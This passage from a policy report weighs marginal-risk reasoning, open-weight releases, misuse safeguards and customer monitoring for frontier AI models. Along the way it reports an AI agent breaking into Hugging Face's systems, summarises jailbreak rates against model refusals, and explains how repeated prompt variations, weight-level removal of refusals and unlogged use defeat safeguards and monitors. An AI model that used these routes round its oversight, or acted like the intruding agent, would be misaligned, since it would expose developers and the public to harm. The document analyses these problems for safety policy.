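One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, so that a company could compare every new model with the technology of 2023, whatever its rivals have released since. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic was doing this in mid-2025 for its initial assessments of how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

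The Forum warns that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", but also that fixed ones could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Companies might be unable to keep to fixed baselines without industry-wide or international standards. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes less informative over time. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would discourage companies from having weaker safeguards than the rest, but the baseline could still drop if enough of them weakened theirs.

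Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also report its results against both a fixed baseline and the current market. Readers would then see how far the risk has risen and how much of the latest increase comes from the new model.

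Another remedy is to limit absolute risk, as aviation does. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The Federal Aviation Administration, not companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

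The strongest defence of marginal risk is that nobody can yet produce a figure like this for AI. Aviation regulators can draw on long experience with component failures, but AI catastrophes are rare or have never happened, and their likelihood depends on circumstances that are hard to predict. A developer may be able to show that novices do no better with its new model than with the old one, even if it cannot say how likely either model is to contribute to an attack. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for comparisons in more ordinary uses of AI, where the correct outcome may be unknown for years or too expensive to establish.

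*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts much of this. It describes risk limits as more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably, and warns that they could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. It recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds. A capability threshold is easier to check, and it does not change when a rival releases a riskier model.

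But the difficulty of measuring absolute risk does not justify every marginal comparison. A developer knows its own previous model well and can test it against the new one under the same conditions, but it knows much less about a rival's model, and the effect on total risk depends on what users and other companies do. A company that considers absolute risk too uncertain to estimate should be equally wary of claiming that weaker safeguards would leave total risk unchanged.

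A fixed limit on each company's risk would let the total risk grow with the number of companies. If ten developers each kept their annual risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1%, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 1% a year. To cap the total, a regulator would have to tighten each company's limit as more companies entered the market.

### The European transport rule

Regulators can use comparisons without lowering standards, as they do for railways and trams. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. France applies this principle to metros and trams under a 2017 decree, and the state's technical service for guided transport, STRMTG, explains how in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

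Like marginal-risk reasoning, the principle starts from what already exists. But the decree requires builders to take account of improvements in professional practice and experience with comparable systems, so the standard tends to rise. A builder that wants to justify a design by comparison must choose a reference system with a good safety record, know it thoroughly, identify every difference from its own system, and get the state's inspectors to accept the choice. By contrast, a developer that compares itself with a careless rival chooses that rival because its safeguards are weak, knows the rival's system mainly from the outside, and needs nobody's approval for the comparison.

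STRMTG also does not let the builder of a new tram line count in its favour the lives it may save by drawing people away from more dangerous roads, because allowing this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. A builder cannot offset a higher risk of derailments or fires with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians either. For AI, an equivalent rule would forbid a company from offsetting a higher risk of catastrophe with better medical advice, or from excusing weak safeguards by arguing that its users would be worse off with a rival.

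The French rule could block a tram that falls slightly short of the standard but might still save lives overall, if the alternative were no tram and more people on the roads. The state accepts this drawback to keep the standard from falling, and it can enforce the same standard on every operator. An AI developer that adopts such a rule voluntarily accepts the drawback while its rivals remain free to ignore the rule.

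## Does keeping weights closed help when comparable weights are public?

A developer that keeps its weights closed delays the point at which anyone can run a model that capable without supervision. The delay ends when another company publishes the weights of a comparable model, which in 2026 usually took four to eight months. Keeping weights closed helps most when those months matter, for example because defenders can use them to repair software, and when the public model is weaker at the skill that makes the closed one dangerous.

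### What publication makes permanent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to monitor, repair or withdraw the model. Licence terms are a poor substitute for that power. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but that people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

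Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap compared with training it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing power for one of the strongest open models of the year. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which small, apparently harmless changes during retraining led to unwanted behaviour that standard tests often failed to catch.

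Closed models can be jailbroken too. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can fix their models when they learn of a jailbreak.

A company that withholds its weights and later decides it was too cautious can still publish them, though the public will have lost some months of benefits. If it publishes them and then discovers a dangerous ability, it cannot take them back. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but a much weaker one once comparable weights are public, because somebody else has already taken the irreversible step.

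### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations have measured the lag. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model, published in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

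| Evaluator | Date | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
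| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 are the number of months since the release of the closed models it matched, GPT-5.2 in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its tests. Epoch AI's later estimate uses different benchmarks and does not show that the gap has widened again.

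Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can differ by several months depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public tests, or on material that resembles them, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Assessments of GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it wrote and kept private.

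First impressions of a new model can be even less accurate. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week after the launch, AISI and CAISI published their tests of its cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The evaluators also tested the models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The most severe outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target, which the best American models achieved for an average of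 20 flaws and Kimi K3 for none.

A public model can also be comparable to a closed one in one skill but not in a closely related one. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on Z.ai's own results comparing GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. On a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Publishing the weights of Mythos 5 at that point would have added little to anyone's ability to find flaws but a good deal to their ability to exploit them.

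None of these lags reflects what a criminal can get from a closed model with an ordinary account. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but the public has to use them with the safeguards on. For a criminal, an open model that never refuses may already be more useful than a closed one that is six months ahead. Publishing the closed model's weights would give the criminal those six months of progress without the safeguards.

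### What a few months are worth

Suppose that publishing a model today would lead to ten extra serious cyberattacks a month, and that a rival will publish an equally capable model in five months. By withholding its weights, the developer prevents 50 attacks. If defenders do nothing in those five months, the delay prevents no further attacks. If they fix enough flaws that the rival's model leads to only six attacks a month instead of ten, the delay also prevents four attacks a month after the rival's release.

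In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing. It describes the model as the first AI able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same researchers concluded that GLM-5.3, by then available to anyone, was also strong at building cyberattacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

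The head start helps only if the fixes reach users before attackers do. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before they ship the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities therefore doesn't protect users until the fixes reach them, and some of the fixes may have shown attackers where to look.

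It is too early to tell how much harm the open models have done. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China describe a case involving a DeepSeek model. Over a few days in late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on the model. The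 reports do not establish that the attack would have failed without it.

### OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an early example of a developer preparing to lose control of a model by publishing its weights. The company postponed the release in July to do more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI then retrained the model under controlled conditions to carry out malicious tasks, trying to do the worst that a skilled outsider could do. Tests of the model as shipped would have revealed little about the danger, because outsiders could remove its refusals and train it further.

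The study focused on biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI gave the model web access and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. OpenAI then compared the retrained versions with its closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models. It reported that the retrained versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. Compared with the other open models, the retrained gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but OpenAI did not consider the increase substantial.

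OpenAI could thus give two separate reasons for publishing. The comparison with o3 suggested that gpt-oss would stay below the fixed "High" danger threshold even if hostile actors used it, which is a claim about absolute risk. Marginal risk was the subject of the comparison with other open models. Özcan and colleagues criticise the decision for relying on a moving target and an internal framework, without outside oversight. The moving-target criticism applies mainly to the marginal comparison, because the "High" threshold does not change when a rival publishes a more dangerous model.

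Epoch AI's scores broadly support the marginal comparison for general ability. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on its index, compared with 145.8 for a Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published 11 days earlier and 142.2 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. The margins of error overlap, so gpt-oss may have been as good as either, but it was not clearly ahead. An index of general ability can't show whether the same is true for biology or hacking, so OpenAI needed the special study.

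The method is limited because OpenAI's engineers could try only the training techniques they knew in 2025, while other people can keep improving the published model for as long as anyone has a copy. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. The delay had no visible effect on competitors. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

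### Releases in 2026

The leading Chinese developers published less about the risks of their 2026 models than OpenAI had about gpt-oss. The Next Web reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. CAISI noted that the company had published no results for the model's cyber skills, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. CAISI published its own assessment three weeks after the release, too late to affect Z.ai's decision to release the model.

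With Kimi K3 the order was different. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The joint British and American evaluation came out on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them. The evaluation was also closer to a marginal-risk assessment than an ordinary capability test is, because UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model as of June. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test of building attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the evaluators did not estimate how many real attacks the difference might lead to.

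Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai gave selected partners early access and planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the model on their own machines can leave these out.

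Z.ai's model card for the published weights, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on more than a dozen tests, including three of hacking. Z.ai acknowledges in the card that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". But the card contains no risk assessment and no estimate of how much harm the release could add to what people could already do with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. On the test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, by Z.ai's figures. It would have been hard to call so large a lead over the best public alternative marginal.

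### American companies and Chinese open models

American companies' adoption of Chinese models looks at first like strong evidence of displacement. The chairmen of the two House committees investigated it for seven months, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as their main examples. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. One Airbnb assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models and running on computers in the United States, handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

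Nobody knows the total use of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China found that companies across the American economy use Chinese open models, but that much of this use is hard to track. Download counts don't help much. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a month, but one person may download a model many times, and a single copy on a company's server may have millions of users.

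The chairmen attribute the trend to the models being cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones, not to American caution. They gave much the same reasons when they opened the DoorDash inquiry in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company with tens of thousands of customer enquiries a day would notice such a difference even if the American models had no safeguards. Some of the difference is also unrelated to openness, since the committees found that leading Chinese developers were running at heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing power.

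Keeping weights closed affects customisation more directly, because a company needs the weights to retrain a model freely or to run it without sending data to the developer. Suppose that 100 companies have chosen a Chinese open model, 60 of them for its price, 30 because they wanted to retrain or host it themselves, and 10 because closed models refused legitimate work. If an American developer published its weights, it could win back the 30, and some of the 60 if its model was cheap to run. If it relaxed its refusals but kept the weights closed, it could win back only the 10. Nobody has published the real proportions, and without them the total number of companies using Chinese models is weak evidence of how many customers developers lose by being cautious.

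The rivals may also gain less than the careful developer loses. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Free downloads can bring a developer influence and improvements made by others, but they do not directly pay for its next model. Some new Chinese licences may change that by requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees add that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If it does so, comparable weights would take longer to become public, and an American developer's decision to withhold its own would protect people for longer.

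### How the safeguards compare

Whether this shift makes anyone less safe depends on who has moved. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. When CAISI asked it to build attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

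Other evaluators found larger gaps. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on the Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI and CAISI had already found that Kimi K3's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests.

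All of these tests understate the difference between the models for a determined attacker. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it only used prompts to try to get past the model's refusals, while anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

For most of the companies in the House investigation, refusals to help with weapons or hacking hardly matter. An Airbnb guest asking about a refund is no worse off if the model would also answer a question about pathogens. A more relevant danger for these companies is that someone takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document it reads. GLM-5.2 resisted such attacks fairly well in CAISI's tests. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, and the model held out longer against newly developed ones than other open models did, though not as long as closed American models. Ordinary commercial use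 may therefore move to open models without much additional harm. The missing safeguards matter much more with the small number of people who want to misuse a model, and they can get the same weights as these companies.

### Distillation

Closed weights do not stop a rival from copying some of a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only an account to use the model. The rival sends the model many questions or tasks, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this to American models through fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their identities. The committees believe much of the apparent Chinese progress depends on abilities extracted this way.

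It is hard to prove that a particular model was distilled from another, because two models may also resemble each other if their developers used similar methods and data. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

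If distillation works as well as the committees believe, a careful developer can shorten its own lead by selling access to its model. The copy may also be more dangerous than the original. MeriTalk reports the House chairmen's concern that distilled models reach American customers without the safeguards of the models they came from. A developer that trains on another model's answers to difficult programming tasks acquires some of that model's skill, but not the original company's filters, monitoring or power to ban users. To slow distillation, the original developer has to detect suspicious accounts or restrict who can use its model.

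Mythos Preview roughly indicates how much even the strictest of these measures can achieve. Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, which should have made its answers hard to collect, but Z.ai published a model with similar skills within about five months. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and trained it for longer on more varied tasks. Z.ai might have learned from other American models that were on sale in the meantime. But restricting access can't prevent other companies from discovering the same methods independently.

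### Openness, restriction and tiered release

People who favour open weights do not usually deny that publication is irreversible, but argue that some of the benefits depend on it. AISI points out that a provider cannot alter or discontinue a model that its users have downloaded, so a hospital or a public authority can rely on it. Certain safety research also requires access to the weights, and AISI does some of this research. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomes competition among laboratories, especially when they let everyone study and modify the resulting models, and suggests that the alarm about cyberattacks may exceed the threat.

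Supporters of openness also object to the power that restriction gives to a few companies. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it decided which defenders would get help first. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. The company profits from this argument, but one example supports it. In July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one such attack can help stop millions more.

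Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His reason, The Next Web reports, is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot change its computer systems that quickly. Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably speed up the growth of threats considerably. Both objections concern frontier models, where publication gives attackers something new. They apply less to an older or weaker model when anyone can already download a better one.

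Another release also brings smaller benefits if good open weights are already available, because safety researchers have a model to study and small companies have one to adapt. A developer that plays down the risk of publishing because rival models are available should play down the benefits too. The strongest reason to publish a second comparable model may be that it is better protected than the first, or that its users have reasons not to rely on a Chinese supplier.

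Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which the conditions for publication become stricter as models become more capable. Developers could still publish most models freely, but for the most advanced ones they would first have to show credible evidence that the risks were manageable. The weights of some of these models might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers get restricted access to medical databases. A university could then examine a powerful model closely without the developer releasing it publicly.

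Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 temporarily, releasing it to selected partners about two weeks before the public. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models and have set no date for lifting the restriction, but they keep the weights and provide access as a service. Giving verified users the weights is riskier, because one careless or dishonest recipient could put a copy online for anyone to download. The developer would have to protect every recipient's copy as well as its own, and would lose much of its ability to see how people used the model.

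A tiered system also depends on developers agreeing where each tier begins. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can openly release a model after minimal evaluation even if another company would consider that model too dangerous to release openly. Until developers share a standard, the strictest tier delays public access only until the least cautious developer able to build a comparable model releases one.

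## What happens when a developer refuses deployments it cannot monitor?

A developer can keep its weights closed and still know little about how customers use its model. Some customers, especially banks, hospitals, law firms and governments, insist on that privacy. Refusing them makes the developer's safety case easier to argue, but they may take their work to a supplier that monitors less.

### Types of unmonitored deployment

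The mildest type is zero data retention, a contract under which nobody keeps logs. The developer or a cloud company runs the model on its servers, which discard each question and answer after processing it. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but they cannot compare it with earlier ones.

The developer can see much less when a model runs on the customer's own machines. The customer can disconnect them from the internet, and then the developer learns only what the customer reports. The developer also has to trust the customer to protect the weights from theft. Classified government networks raise the same problems, and secrecy rules may stop officials from telling the developer about an incident.

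Customers often have good reasons for wanting these arrangements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes firms whose rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. These firms also have to notify all their own customers and update contracts if another company stores their data. Stored data is also exposed to theft and court orders. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said this did not affect customers with no-log contracts, because it had never had their data. Other customers want independence from the supplier.

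Without logs, the developer mainly loses the ability to connect one request with another. Someone can get past a model's refusals by sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, 300 attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. A monitor with logs could notice the repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites such repeated attempts, along with state espionage and data extortion, as reasons for storing conversations.

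The use of stolen passwords is also hard to detect, because the requests come from a legitimate customer's account and only the change in behaviour looks suspicious. In September 2026 Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). If a developer cannot look for such patterns, its safety case has to rely on filters that check one request at a time, on knowing who the customer is, or on the model being too weak to do serious harm.

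### What monitoring costs

Published figures for the extra computing power that safeguards require range from about 1% to more than 20%, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Small detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full course of the task. When OpenAI published the figure in August, the system covered all use of Astra with tools, as well as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The company says the overhead varies substantially between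 workloads.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the 20% is an internal research cost that the company does not intend to pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If the system covered a quarter of the computing OpenAI uses to run models, it would increase that computing by 5%.

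Filters against misuse have become much cheaper to run. An earlier version of Anthropic's filters increased computing costs by 23.7%, and Anthropic says the next version increases them by about 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain the saving in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A simple detector reads internal activity that the model already produces, which takes almost no extra computing, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate model for closer inspection. In a month of background testing on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

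These filters are inexpensive and don't need stored logs, so a developer can leave them on for customers it cannot otherwise monitor. Following an agent through a long task may cost more.

Monitoring also burdens users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company's own software is calling the model directly, the task stops.

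### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The largest cost of refusing unmonitored use may be lost customers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and required business customers, including those with no-log terms for older models, to let it or its cloud partners keep their conversations for 30 days. Approved reviewers could read a conversation only in limited circumstances, for example after an automated system flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

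OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and on 19 August promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep no-log terms for eligible customers. It also said, without naming Anthropic, that requiring customers to let a provider keep sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' obligations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* called the move a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic.

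Some customers had already turned Fable 5 down. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model during a legal review and told them to use Microsoft alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. But employees could still use every other Claude model because those remained under no-log terms, the Free Press Journal reported. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because they would have exposed its private test questions. DeepLearning.AI reports that many other businesses also declined the model, but gives no figures.

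Microsoft's response shows that a customer who is refused a model can also fall back on an older one from the same developer. Anthropic could then keep some of the revenue. Use of the older model would still leave no logs, but a weaker model would give less help to anyone who misused it.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a scheme for customers to hold the logs themselves, and offered eligible customers no-log terms on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the scheme was ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as a reversal after pressure from customers. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5 and all later Fable and Mythos models. The temporary exception is mainly for companies' internal use of the Fable models, now including Fable 5.2, and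 does not cover the Mythos models.

Anthropic kept the strict version of its rule for 12 weeks and made the concession 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests competitive pressure, but Anthropic says it developed the scheme with more than 100 customers, and that work must have begun before the announcement. Customers' complaints probably prompted the work, and OpenAI's offer may have made it harder to keep refusing them in the meantime.

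### Customer-held logs

Anthropic's scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert that contains neither the questions nor the answers. The customer's security team can then look up the conversations and determine what happened.

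OpenAI's planned equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across requests but sends OpenAI a limited signal.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Checks across requests? | Who learns of a suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | Anthropic or a cloud partner, for 30 days | Yes | Anthropic |
| No-log terms | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer |
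| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer, while OpenAI sees the type and severity |

The last column matters most when the customer is the attacker. A bank has good reason to investigate an alert that somebody may have stolen an employee's password, but a front company set up to carry out attacks would ignore it. OpenAI could at least use its own signal to act against the account, although its staff could not read the conversations to check whether the signal was right.

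Customers take on some of the cost and work. Anthropic doesn't charge for its scheme, but the cloud provider bills for storing and reading the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank can probably manage this more easily than a small clinic.

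Customer-held logs also don't settle every privacy concern. DeepLearning.AI points out that the AI company's software still has to unlock and read the data, wherever the customer keeps it. When the two companies announced their schemes, neither had published an independent audit or addressed whether a court could obtain a customer's logs in a lawsuit against the AI company.

For a conservative safety case, these schemes provide some protection but may not provide any field evidence. Anthropic could not learn from an incident that a customer investigated and kept to itself. A contract could recover some of that evidence for the developer by requiring customers to report confirmed misuse, with confidential details removed.

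### Vetted access and on-site monitoring

Developers can reduce the risk of dishonest customers by vetting them before granting access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing programme, the US government and approved biology researchers. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to a wider group of defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Vetting can't stop someone from using a password stolen later or an agent from exceeding its instructions, so it works best alongside monitoring, and Anthropic uses both for Mythos.

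On a network with no outside connection, the monitor would have to run on site. Anthropic's scheme comes close to this on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, where the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. On an isolated network, the customer would have to operate them. The developer could supply filters that need little compute with the model, but it could not confirm that they were still switched on, or update them quickly after somebody found a way round them. Inspectors with security clearance could check periodically, but the developer would be relying on their reports, and a safety case would have to allow for whatever happened between visits.

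### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented case of an AI developer refusing a customer's terms is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. The dispute was about Anthropic's influence over its own model and limits on how the military could use Claude, not directly about monitoring. It is still relevant because a developer that cannot observe a deployment can do little to enforce limits on its use.

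Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in later negotiations the company sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a danger to national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

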